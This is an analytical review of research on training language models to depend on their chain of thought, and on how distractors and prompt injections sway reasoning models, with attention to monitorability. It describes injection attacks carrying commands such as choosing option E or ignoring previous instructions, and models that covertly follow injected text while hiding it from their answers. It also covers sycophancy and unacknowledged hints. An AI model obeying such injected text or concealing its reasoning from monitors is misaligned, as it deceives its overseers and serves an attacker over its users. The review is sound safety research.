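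Someone who cares mainly about monitoring might reasonably accept the loss of silent recoveries. The model has to answer as soon as the chain ends, so it can't write that the sign is wrong, and a monitor would see a chain that adds 8 followed by an answer that subtracts it. But the formula doesn't require the new answer to follow from the chain, so an answer of 500 would satisfy it as well as 28.

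Shihab and colleagues also tried an objective that pushes the model towards giving every possible answer the same probability after a broken chain. This should make the model unsure instead of confidently answering 28, which seems a better response to a contradiction. The objective raised sensitivity but reduced accuracy more than the KL version did, so they did not adopt it.

The choice of edits matters a lot. Random operator swaps raised sensitivity on GSM8K to only 61.2%. Shihab and colleagues reached 85.1% by training a small separate model to find short edits that break the reasoning and change the answer as much as possible. In maths problems, 72% of its edits fell in the last 30% of the steps. In questions that draw on two documents, it learned to replace the person or thing connecting them, and it could then alter a later sentence to match. CSR trains a model to change its answer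 in response to edits much like those an attacker would look for, whereas adversarial training normally teaches a model to resist them.

The trained models also followed kinds of errors that were absent from their training. After training on arithmetic signs, models changed 71.4% of their answers when an edit altered a comparison, against 12.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. When an edit altered words such as "all" and "some", they changed 64.2%, against 8.7%. This is good evidence that CSR teaches a general dependence on the chain, as its designers want. That dependence therefore probably extends to errors that someone else inserts into the chain.

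Shihab and colleagues anticipate the objection that such a model will be fragile, and they answer it with a paraphrase test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the share of correct answers that survived rewording of the reasoning chain rose from 78.2% to 94.3% with training. The trained model is therefore less affected by wording, though far more affected by content. But a reworded chain contains no error, so this test can't show whether the model can reject a bad step.

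They also report that accuracy on "natural adversarial" items rose by 7.6 to 8.3 points, but their discussion of robustness doesn't describe the items. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to ordinary examples that models tend to get wrong, not inputs built by an attacker, so the gain is probably weak evidence of robustness to hostile text.

Sampling several chains and taking the majority answer is a more promising reply. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.5% to 85.7% for the CSR model and from 81.3% to 84.1% for the ordinary model. If each answer follows its own chain closely, the other chains can outvote an occasional mistake in one. That would make up for some of the model's lost ability to recover from its own mistakes, but it would help much less if the same misleading text affected every chain.

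### Training on disrupted reasoning

Swaroop and colleagues use their log-probability score to select training examples. Their method, LIFT, trains the model on continuations in which replacing a step with an irrelevant fact made the original answer much less likely.

The facts come from a collection of equations and statements that the researchers sorted by topic. The program finds the topic closest to the original step, then picks the fact in that topic that is least similar to the step.

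LIFT keeps only continuations that score between 0.5 and 8, and the lower limit removes most recoveries along with the bypasses. It therefore trains the model on few examples of noticing an irrelevant statement and setting it aside, and on many examples of what to write after failing to do so. Unlike CSR, LIFT does not penalise recoveries.

For the two Qwen models, the researchers made recovery even rarer by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. They said they used 1.6 for the continuations so that the model would explore other directions instead of returning to its original answer. At that temperature, a token that would normally be 100 times as likely as another is only about 18 times as likely, so some of the disruption in the training data must come from randomness and not from the inserted fact. Mistral-7B's continuations used a temperature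 of 0.2, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, so its examples should be closer to its normal behavior.

The question, the steps before the edit and the inserted fact have zero weight in training, so the model does not learn to write irrelevant facts. The reasoning after the inserted fact has a weight between 0.05 and 1. This weight rises with the score, so the model learns more from examples where the irrelevant fact disrupted the original answer more.

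To protect accuracy, LIFT adds the correct answer to the end of traces whose weight exceeds a threshold. In these traces, an irrelevant fact has made the reasoning go wrong, so the correct answer may not follow from anything the model has just written. The final line could then teach the model to bypass its reasoning, while the rest of the example teaches it to follow a bad step. However, the final answers that LIFT adds are always correct, whereas CSR directly pushes the model away from correct answers.

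Accuracy and step dependence changed as follows on GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining facts). The baseline models were fine-tuned only on final answers.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LIFT | Score, baseline | Score, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 90% | 87% | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| | SVAMP | 97% | 95% | 0.54 | 0.98 |
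| | StrategyQA | 87% | 91% | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 50% | 41% | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| | SVAMP | 70% | 69% | 1.04 | 2.01 |
| | StrategyQA | 77% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.72 |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, an irrelevant fact made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely before LIFT and about 3.8 times less likely afterwards. The model solved roughly nine in ten problems correctly, so the answer that became less likely was usually correct.

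This doesn't prove that the model became easier to distract. The irrelevant fact replaces a real step, so the higher score could reflect either the added fact or the loss of the step. Qwen3-8B's truncation score, which involves no inserted text, also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66. This suggests that the model came to need its steps more. Measuring distraction alone would require adding the fact while keeping the original step.

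Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy for any of the three models they trained. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral-7B's fall on GSM8K from 50% (±5 points) to 41% (±2 points), since the two ranges do not overlap. A rise on StrategyQA nearly offsets the fall in the average over the three datasets, but the loss is substantial for someone who wants the model for multistep arithmetic.

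### Rewarding reasoning that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes REMUL, a method that does not damage the reasoning chain. It is based on the idea that reasoning is more likely to be faithful if another model can pick it up halfway and reach the same conclusion.

One model, the speaker, writes a chain and an answer. The training program cuts the chain at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gives the part before each cut, along with the question, to three other models, the listeners. Each listener continues the chain from the cut and gives its own answer. The speaker gets a point each time a listener's answer matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct, up to nine points per chain.

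The researchers tested whether this made models more faithful by using the same kind of hint test as Anthropic, with hints such as a user's opinion that the answer was option A. After training with the matching reward, Qwen3-14B was 4.1 percentage points more likely to acknowledge hints that changed its answer, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 3.7 points on acknowledging hints and lost 2.2 on accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 2.9 points across both models but lowered their acknowledgment of hints by 1.8.

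Rewarding both did not solve the problem. When the researchers gave the speaker three extra points for a correct answer, Qwen3-14B ended up about 1.5 points less accurate than before any training, and its hint score fell by about 2.2 points. They conclude that the two rewards compete when a model optimises them together.

REMUL therefore trains the speaker in two separate stages. It first uses the matching reward, then fine-tunes the speaker on correct answers while excluding the reasoning from the training signal. Together, the two stages raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 1.8 points and its hint score by 2.5 points. The second stage could teach the model to find the answer without using its reasoning, since it reinforces the correct answer whatever reasoning comes before it. The hint score suggests that this did not happen much, though some of the gain from the first stage disappeared.

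The effect on recovery depends on when the recovery happens. Suppose the speaker makes an error early and corrects it in the last quarter of the chain, which the listeners never see. If the listeners carry the error through to a wrong answer, their answers will not match the speaker's, and the speaker will lose points for having corrected itself. If they catch the error, as capable models sometimes will, the speaker loses nothing. The speaker is therefore less likely to lose points for an early correction than for a late one, and least likely to lose them if its chain never changes direction.

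Sivakumaran and colleagues found that their improved chains were shorter and more linear. Such chains are generally easier to check. But models often recover from mistakes by backtracking (abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another), so favoring direct chains may also remove some useful corrections.

One of REMUL's faithfulness tests gives similar evidence. Like other scores that count only changed answers, it treats any recovery from an inserted mistake as a sign that the model is not following its reasoning. REMUL improved the score on this test, which means that inserted mistakes changed the trained models' answers more often.

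### Blocking the direct route from question to answer

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answer depend on the question only through the chain of thought. Formally, once we know the chain, also knowing the question should not help us predict the model's answer. Ordinary models don't meet this condition because they can still read the question while writing the answer.

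CASE fine-tunes the model on four kinds of example.

| Question | Chain | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Correct |
| Original | Argues for a wrong answer | That wrong answer |
| With a misleading cue added | Correct | Correct |
| Removed | Correct | Correct |

The first kind teaches the model to write both the chain and the answer. The other three teach only the answer, so the model does not learn to write bad chains. But the second kind teaches it to accept them, because the model sees a question that the chain contradicts and learns to answer according to the chain.

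CASE also changes how the model runs after training. Once the model has finished its chain, a mask sets its attention to the question to zero, so it can't draw directly on the question while writing the answer. The question is still visible while the model writes the chain. The options in multiple-choice problems and the statement to be judged in true-or-false problems stay visible even after the chain is finished.

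Wang and colleagues tested the direct route from question to answer by keeping a chain fixed and swapping the question for a different one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer 35.8% of the time before CASE training and 0.2% of the time afterwards. When they replaced the whole chain with dots, the original model changed 4.2% of its answers and the CASE model changed 63.6%. Accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.4% after CASE training.

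The mask accounts for most of this reduction. Alone, it reduced the effect of swapping the question to 1.8%, while training alone reduced it only to 23.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set, the mask alone lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.4%, and adding the training raised it to 86.8%. On StrategyQA, however, swapping the question changed the Llama model's answer more often after CASE (48.0%) than before (38.2%), perhaps because the statement to be judged is still visible.

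In another test, they replaced the chain with one that argued for a wrong answer. On ARC-Easy, the original Llama model changed its answer 96.2% of the time, although removing the chain altogether had barely affected its answers. Being able to answer without a chain therefore gave it little protection against one that was wrong throughout. The small models in Jia and Mu's experiments mostly ignored a single altered number in easy arithmetic, but a single bad step leaves good steps around it.

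CASE raised the figure on ARC-Easy only to 97.6%, since the original model already had little resistance to wrong chains. The original model was more resistant on StrategyQA, where wrong chains changed its answer 61.2% of the time. CASE raised that rate to 83.4%, so on StrategyQA it did make the model more likely to follow bad reasoning.

The mask should help against distractors in the prompt. An irrelevant sentence, such as the one about the age of Claire's father, can no longer affect the answer directly, so any error it causes is more likely to appear in the chain.

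The protection is incomplete for two reasons. First, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the model processed each token of the chain while it could still attend to the question, so its internal representation of the chain may carry information from the question that the words do not show. The answer can draw on that representation. Second, the distractor can mislead the model while it writes the chain, before the mask is active. The training examples with misleading cues don't address the second problem, because they supply a correct chain and never make the model write one despite the cue.

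A stricter design would delete the question and have the model answer from the chain's text alone. Wang and colleagues tried this at inference time and found that masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness. They decided against training a model from the outset to answer from its chain alone, because it might learn to write poor chains that just state the answer.

The mask prevents the model from checking its chain against the question before answering. Suppose the chain adds the price of Jessie's crayons instead of subtracting it. An ordinary model might still use the fact that she bought them, which is in the question, to correct the error at the last moment and answer 12. With the mask, the model can only use whatever information about the purchase remains in its representation of the chain. This matters most when an error comes late in the chain, or when someone else has altered the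 text.

However, while the model is still writing its chain, it can reread the question and correct the wrong sign in the text. The mask mainly prevents silent corrections, which is largely a gain for monitoring because a silent correction leaves an answer that contradicts the visible reasoning. This seems a better compromise than CSR, which gives the model no place to write a correction and then penalizes it for giving the right answer. The training examples with wrong chains are harder to defend because they teach the model to accept bad reasoning even when the question is visible.

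### Rewarding steps that the model cannot do without

Basu and Chakraborty propose a method called Contrastive Step Reinforcement. During reinforcement learning, the training program deletes a random step from the model's reasoning chain. It rewards the model if the answer changes and penalizes the model if it does not.

Deleting a step gives the model no false statement to reject, but the model may still be able to reconstruct what is missing. If the line that gives the triangle's hypotenuse is deleted, a capable model can work out 13 again from the other two sides and answer 30. The method would penalise the model for doing so, and would also tend to penalise careful checking. When a model verifies a result that was already right, deleting the check leaves the answer unchanged, and so does deleting the original calculation if the check repeats it. A model could therefore improve its score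 by doing each step only once, which would make it less able to notice mistakes.

So far the method has been tested only on a very small scale, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 GSM8K problems. The average reward was −0.141 with the new method, −0.129 with a variant that adds a stability constraint, and −0.343 with both CSR and an ordinary reward for correct answers. Basu and Chakraborty take this as evidence that rewarding step dependence directly works better. But their comparison lists only each method's average reward and training time, not accuracy or step dependence after training. The methods also use different rewards, so their averages may not be comparable.

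The variant's constraint is meant to guarantee that training doesn't weaken step dependence. It requires the average KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without a deleted step to stay above −0.05. A KL divergence can't be negative, so no model could violate this requirement. The measured value was about 0.0000035, which means that deleting a step made almost no difference to the answer probabilities. On this evidence, the trial did not produce a model that depends on its steps.

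Some existing models already score highly without a special objective. In a survey of 16 models, Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a sentence changed the answer to GSM8K problems 91.3% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 87.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 8.8% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But they also cite Han and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. If both findings hold, the effect of such training must depend on how it is done or on which aspect of faithfulness researchers measure.

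### Distractors, injections and misleading hints

None of the main evaluations of these five methods included a prompt injection. Several included irrelevant or misleading text, but few of those show whether training made the model easier to mislead.

CSR has the most favourable results. Shihab and colleagues report that its stability score for "distractor" changes on HotpotQA rose from 71.4% to 91.8%, but they don't describe the distractors in the table. In another test, the model retrieved five passages for each question and reasoned over them. Step sensitivity rose from 18.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy stayed almost the same, at 41.7% compared with 42.1%. Retrieved passages often include irrelevant ones, so a large increase in distractibility would probably have lowered accuracy. However, the test had no comparison with clean passages, and CSR increased step sensitivity much less than it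 did in arithmetic.

LIFT's evaluation put irrelevant facts only inside the reasoning, where their effect grew. Swaroop and colleagues did not add irrelevant sentences to the questions. REMUL's hint test does put misleading text in the question, but it scores only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A model could be swayed more often than before and still score better if its output acknowledged the hint's influence more often. CASE's swapped questions measure how much a question can affect the answer once the chain is fixed, but not whether a distractor would spoil a chain the model writes itself.

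The trial of Contrastive Step Reinforcement did not report a test of this kind, but Basu and Chakraborty compared step dependence with sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, in 11 existing models. Their step score combines how often deleting a step changes the answer with how rarely a single step is enough to produce it. Models with higher scores tended to be more sycophantic (rank correlation 0.53). They suggest that these models take in manipulative text because they make more use of what they read in general.

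With only 11 models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the models differ in many ways besides step dependence. There are also exceptions. For example, Phi-4-reasoning had a higher step score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.71 vs. 0.62) but was sycophantic less often (8.2% vs. 21.6% of cases).

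## Irrelevant text in the prompt

A distractor in a question can reach the answer through the chain of thought or around it, and step dependence should affect the two routes differently. Suppose that the model treats the distractor as relevant in a share u of its chains, and that the answer goes wrong as a result in a share f of those. In the remaining chains, suppose that the distractor spoils the answer anyway in a share d. The total share of answers lost is then

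u × f + (1 − u) × d

More step dependence should raise f, because the answer follows a bad step more often. It may also lower d if the training blocks the direct route from question to answer, as Wang and colleagues' mask partly does. Step dependence has no obvious effect on u, which depends on whether the model can separate relevant from irrelevant text while it is still reasoning. Step-dependent models should be easy to distract if u is high, but could even be harder to distract than ordinary models if u is low.

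Distractors do get into models' reasoning chains. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues generated grade-school maths problems from graphs of quantities to control exactly which irrelevant quantities each problem contained. The distractors affected both which reasoning path models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic. A monitor could spot reasoning that uses an irrelevant quantity, but an arithmetic error is harder to trace to the distractor because the chain may name only the right quantities.

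### Documents, chat histories and hard negatives

Deployed models often read irrelevant text much longer than a sentence about someone's father. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark built from eleven existing datasets. The datasets cover questions about retrieved documents, reasoning problems, alignment tests, and customer-service tasks that require tools. Models received the 2,766 problems in four versions: alone, after randomly chosen documents, after unrelated chat histories, and after "hard negatives".

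A hard negative looks relevant to the question but doesn't help to answer it. Some came with the original datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others. A checking stage then removed any that changed the answer or revealed it. Outside the contest-maths set, most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
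| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from the distilled Llama model in the bottom row of their table. Their averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down. The model's score on retail customer service fell from 10.2 to 0.8 with hard negatives, which accounts for much of the fall. An ordinary average of its eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of about 23 points compared with 30 for the harmonic mean, which is still large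 given that the added text should have made no difference.

Outside the tool-use tasks, a problem generally counted as solved if any of several attempts, often eight, was correct. Someone who asks only once would therefore see lower accuracy than the table shows, with or without distractors.

Hard negatives lowered Gemini's scores by very different amounts across tasks. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, its scores fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. On retail customer service, its score fell from 74.8 to 25.2, but on contest maths it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. The maths distractors were shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Contest problems also state everything the solver needs in a few lines, whereas the other tasks require the model to find its evidence in a large amount of text. Distraction seems to do the most harm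 when selecting the evidence is the hard part of the task.

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that random text is enough to cause misalignment needs correcting, because the scores they cite were measured with hard negatives, according to their own table. On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7, while random documents lowered them only to 90.0 and 87.0. Another result in the table supports the claim better, as unrelated chats cut Gemini's score on a test for signs of a survival instinct from 84.4 to 53.7. But irrelevant text doesn't always change this kind of behaviour for the worse, since random documents made Gemini refuse more prompts designed to get around its safety training (49% on average, up from 38%).

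Lee and colleagues also ran reasoning models as agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools helped when there were no distractors. With any of the three kinds of distractor, the agent did worse than the same model without tools. Their explanation is that the agent relies on what its tools return, that conclusions based on a distractor re-enter the context and shape later steps, and that this leads the agent to call the retriever again and collect more irrelevant text.

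If that is right, the agents' losses come partly from a high f, since each step relies on the one before. But an agent also reads more text and makes more decisions than a model that answers directly, and either could lower its score. Lee and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so NoisyBench can't show whether reasoning training made these models more or less distractible.

### Longer chains and attention to distractors

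When the prompt contained hard negatives, answers with longer chains were less accurate on every dataset and for every model that Lee and colleagues compared. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. Lee and colleagues had models answer each question five times, sorted the answers by length and compared the accuracy of the resulting groups. This method follows Gema and colleagues' 2025 work on inverse scaling, where more computation gives worse results.

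This looks like the reverse of what Zaremba and colleagues found when they gave OpenAI's models more computation and saw fewer attacks succeed. But Zaremba and colleagues changed how much the model could reason, while Lee and colleagues let the model decide and looked at the results afterwards. Comparing five answers to the same question rules out the simplest objection, that hard questions get long answers, but an attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong. A model that uses a distractor in its reasoning, reaches a contradiction and starts again will write more than one that ignored the distractor. Cutting its reasoning short would not necessarily have made the answer correct.

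The two findings may also apply to different kinds of text. A command to send money looks out of place in a research task, so a model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect it. A hard negative is on topic, so rereading it would not reveal the same mismatch.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that models spend their extra reasoning on the distractor. They sorted question–distractor pairs by how similar the two texts were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the reasoning chains grew longer. Longer distractors, however, went with slightly shorter outputs, so the model was probably checking whether the distractor was relevant, not just processing a longer prompt.

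To measure which parts of a prompt a model attends to, they used short arithmetic problems from Gema and colleagues. In one, you have a cat and a dog, and the added distractor gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended far more to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

Reducing a model's attention to irrelevant text may not help, because a model has to attend to a sentence in order to reject it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar fix for typing errors. It found that misspelt words break into unusual tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention. Suppressing attention to the most unusual tokens lowered accuracy by as much as 31 points on GSM8K, because the model had been using the fragments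 to work out what the words were. A misspelt word carries information that a true distractor doesn't, so the result may not transfer directly to irrelevant text. It does show that when a model answers wrongly, high attention to part of the prompt is weak evidence that the attention caused the error.

### Tasks hidden in the prompt

A distractor can also be a task that competes with the main one. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) hid problems inside the user's prompt and asked the model to solve them before it continued. The problems were contest maths, programming, logic puzzles, sequences of brackets to complete, and simple arithmetic. Each came with a command that conflicted with the real task, such as to always choose option E in a multiple-choice test or to favour one of two answers being compared.

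For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary prompt injections, which gave the command without a problem to solve. They averaged the results over four variants, including one that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of their six models on general knowledge (MMLU-Redux), mathematics (MATH-500) and calling software functions (BFCL).

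| Injected text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: knowledge | Maths | Functions | DeepSeek-R1: knowledge | Maths | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 98.0 | 55.3 | 89.2 | 96.1 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary injection | 88.9 | 80.3 | 53.4 | under 1 | under 1 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic | 89.9 | 74.4 | 53.7 | under 1 | 2.2 | 38.4 |
| Contest maths | 88.2 | 95.7 | 53.2 | under 1 | 1.4 | 22.3 |
| Programming | 87.2 | 73.1 | 53.5 | under 1 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
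| Logic puzzle | 84.9 | 69.2 | 52.5 | under 1 | under 1 | 19.6 |
| Brackets | 87.6 | 94.8 | 53.2 | under 1 | under 1 | 44.2 |

Claude was much more robust than R1, although its maths score still fell substantially, from 98.0% to 69.2%. Both models reason at length before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain why only R1's performance collapsed.

R1's collapse on knowledge questions seems to have come from following the command to choose E, which it should have ignored, rather than from distraction in the usual sense. A model too confused to think about a four-option question would still guess correctly about a quarter of the time, but R1 scored below 1%. Ordinary injections had the same effect, even though they contained no hidden problem to occupy its reasoning.

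On other tasks, the hidden problems did lower performance more than ordinary injections. An ordinary injection lowered R1's function-calling score only slightly, from 49.8% to 46.2%, but a programming problem lowered it to 9.2%, and the average output grew from 347 tokens to nearly 4,000. On knowledge questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 had an accuracy of 63.2% without an injection, 50.4% with an ordinary one and 17.1% with a programming problem.

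Some of this damage may come from the model reaching its token limit. On an instruction-following test, the distilled model averaged 28,718 tokens out of a maximum of 32,768 when the prompt contained a hidden programming problem. Many of its chains must have come close to the limit, and some probably reached it before the model had dealt with the user's request. A monitor could easily see what went wrong in such a chain.

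The final answer often reveals less about the distraction than the chain does. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to sort the distracted responses into three groups. In implicit compliance, the model goes straight to the hidden task without mentioning that it conflicts with the real one. In overt compliance, the model acknowledges the injected instruction in both the chain and the answer. In covert compliance, the model follows the instruction in the chain, but the answer reads as though it came from the original question alone. Of R1's distracted responses, 75% were covert and only 6% overt. The covert share was 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 36% for Qwen3-4B.

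These are shares of the responses in which the attack had some effect, so they don't measure how often each model was misled. The word "covert" may also suggest more intent than the experiment supports. In the judging task, an ordinary injection contained instructions to give certain scores and not to mention the instruction, so a model that leaves it out of its answer is also following the injected text. A one-letter answer also has no room for an explanation.

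Whatever its cause, covert compliance is a strong reason to read the chain of thought. The distractor passes from the prompt into the chain, where it is visible, and then affects the answer, so someone who reads only the answer will miss it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with and without a final training stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This comes closer than their other comparisons to isolating the effect of reasoning training. They conclude that this stage improves accuracy on clean prompts and makes the model more distractible. But in the October 2025 version of the paper, the table as labeled shows the opposite.

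On knowledge questions with arithmetic distractors, for example, the column headed "with" reinforcement learning has 9.66% and the column headed "without" has 0.68%. Swapping the headings would make the numbers agree with the text, so the columns are most likely mislabelled, though the text could be wrong instead. The comparison can't be used as evidence for either side until a corrected version shows which is wrong.

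### Reasoning models compared with other models

Some of the best evidence that reasoning filters out distractors comes from arithmetic in Bengali. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) added irrelevant details to word problems from MGSM and MSVAMP to make 3,685 altered problems. The details were quantities belonging to other people or places, irrelevant properties of the objects in the problem, or events with no effect, such as a purchase that someone plans and then cancels. A second model and a native Bengali speaker checked that the answers had not changed. The altered problems contained 2.7 distractors on average, so this is a harder test than adding a single sentence.

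Five ordinary models, given worked examples and reasoning step by step, lost between 18.1 and 40.7 percentage points of accuracy on MSVAMP when the distractors were present. Two Qwen3 reasoning models lost 15.1 and 14.2 points. Some of the ordinary models started from a much lower accuracy, so it helps to compare the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. Qwen3-4B kept 81%, falling from 78.2% on the original problems to 63.1% on the altered ones. Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size, kept 47%, falling from 60.7% to 28.8%.

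Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception. It lost only 3.2 points on MGSM, but it had solved just 26.4% of the original problems.

The reasoning models did this by writing more. Qwen3-8B used about 1,800 tokens per original MSVAMP problem and 3,500 per altered one. Longer reasoning therefore went with greater robustness when Al Nazi and colleagues compared different models, but with more errors when Lee and colleagues compared different attempts by the same model. These findings are consistent if models write more whenever they have difficulty with a problem, and some models are better at overcoming that difficulty.

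The Qwen3 models' advantage in the Bengali comparison could come from their reasoning, their general training or their knowledge of Bengali, since they differ from the other models in all three.

Reasoning and ordinary models that read images can be matched more closely, and the result is the opposite. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, such as charts and diagrams, and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same underlying network. Five of the reasoning models come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from Qwen3-VL-8B.

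Below, the last two columns follow from the rates that Sun and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Outputs that mention the distractor | Wrong when they mention it | Wrong when they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (ordinary) | 6.3 | 19.0% | 47% | 21% |
| R1-OneVision | 10.7 | 25.1% | 61% | 31% |
| MM-Eureka | 9.7 | 21.9% | 45% | 23% |
| MMR1 | 8.1 | 31.4% | 35% | 20% |
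| Vision-R1 | 11.1 | 19.0% | 58% | 28% |
| OpenVLThinker | 12.8 | 26.5% | 43% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL (ordinary) | 1.2 | 37.5% | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 4.0 | 38.9% | 33% | 10% |

Each of the six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the ordinary model it came from. Five also mentioned the distractor more often, and the sixth, Vision-R1, mentioned it equally often. The extra loss of accuracy appeared only when the added material had a meaning the model could reason about. When Sun and colleagues instead degraded the same 506 images with effects such as blur and noise, the reasoning models were about as robust as the ordinary ones.

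Every model in the table was wrong more often when it mentioned the distractor. However, many correct answers mentioned it too, and a model may bring up an irrelevant label to dismiss it. Reasoning models also tend to write more, which gives them more chances to mention anything in the image.

The two Qwen3-VL models mentioned the distractor about equally often. But the reasoning version was wrong more often than the other when it mentioned the distractor (33% compared with 22%) and slightly less often when it didn't (10% compared with 13%). More step dependence would produce this pattern, with a higher f and a lower d.

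The Qwen2.5-VL models don't show the same pattern, however. Three of the five reasoning versions were wrong less often than the ordinary model when they mentioned the distractor. The wrong answers also include problems that the models would have failed anyway, and harder problems may prompt more mentions. I therefore take the result from one pair as only a hint.

Sun and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models. GPT-5, a reasoning model, lost 3.6 points, and GPT-4o lost 7.5. Newer and more capable models may therefore be less distractible overall, even if reasoning training by itself makes models more distractible.

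The newest frontier model in these studies is GPT-5.4, which Zhu and colleagues tested with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. When one word in ten had a typing error, its average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning on. Swapping adjacent letters lowered accuracy less, but the drop was again larger with reasoning on.

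This comparison is well matched because both sides use the same model. But typing errors differ from distractors because they damage text that the model needs. If an error turns one number into another, a model that reasons carefully from the new number will get the original problem wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K, at least in the open models they studied closely.

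Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" was their closest test to ordinary irrelevant text, and it barely changed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems and 84.0% with the filler. Empty words are evidently easy to ignore, as one would expect if distractors lower accuracy by seeming relevant.

Distractors can also affect judgements that involve no calculation. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences before moral choices. Descriptions of unpleasant experiences, such as a foul smell, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the clearly right action by an average of about 30 percentage points.

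Unpleasant descriptions lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any model, so neutral text must account for about 20 points of Llama's 30-point fall. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models that answered without reasoning, and the effects were smaller in GPT-4.1.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-4B did not help much. In one reasoning chain, the model mentioned an untidy roommate from the irrelevant description, reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, and took this into account when judging what the user would do. The model did not filter out the distractor, but a monitor could flag it because it appears in the reasoning.

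### Varying step dependence alone

None of these comparisons isolates step dependence. Reasoning training changes how closely a model's answers follow its steps, but it also changes how much the model writes, how often it checks its work, and what it knows. Switching reasoning on and off in one model removes some of these differences, yet it still changes both how much the model reasons and how much it relies on that reasoning.

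The formula at the start of this discussion shows why the distinction matters. In an invented example, suppose an ordinary model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time when a distractor enters its chain as relevant (f), and the distractor otherwise spoils 10% of answers (d). Suppose also that training for step dependence raises f to 90% and lowers d to 2%.

| Chains that treat the distractor as relevant (u) | Answers lost before training | Answers lost after training |
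|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 19.6% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 37.2% |

With these figures, the training makes the model more robust if u is below about 17% and less robust if it is above. In the middle row, the total hardly changes, but the share of lost answers in which the distractor is visible in the chain rises from 56% to 92%, which someone relying on a monitor might welcome.

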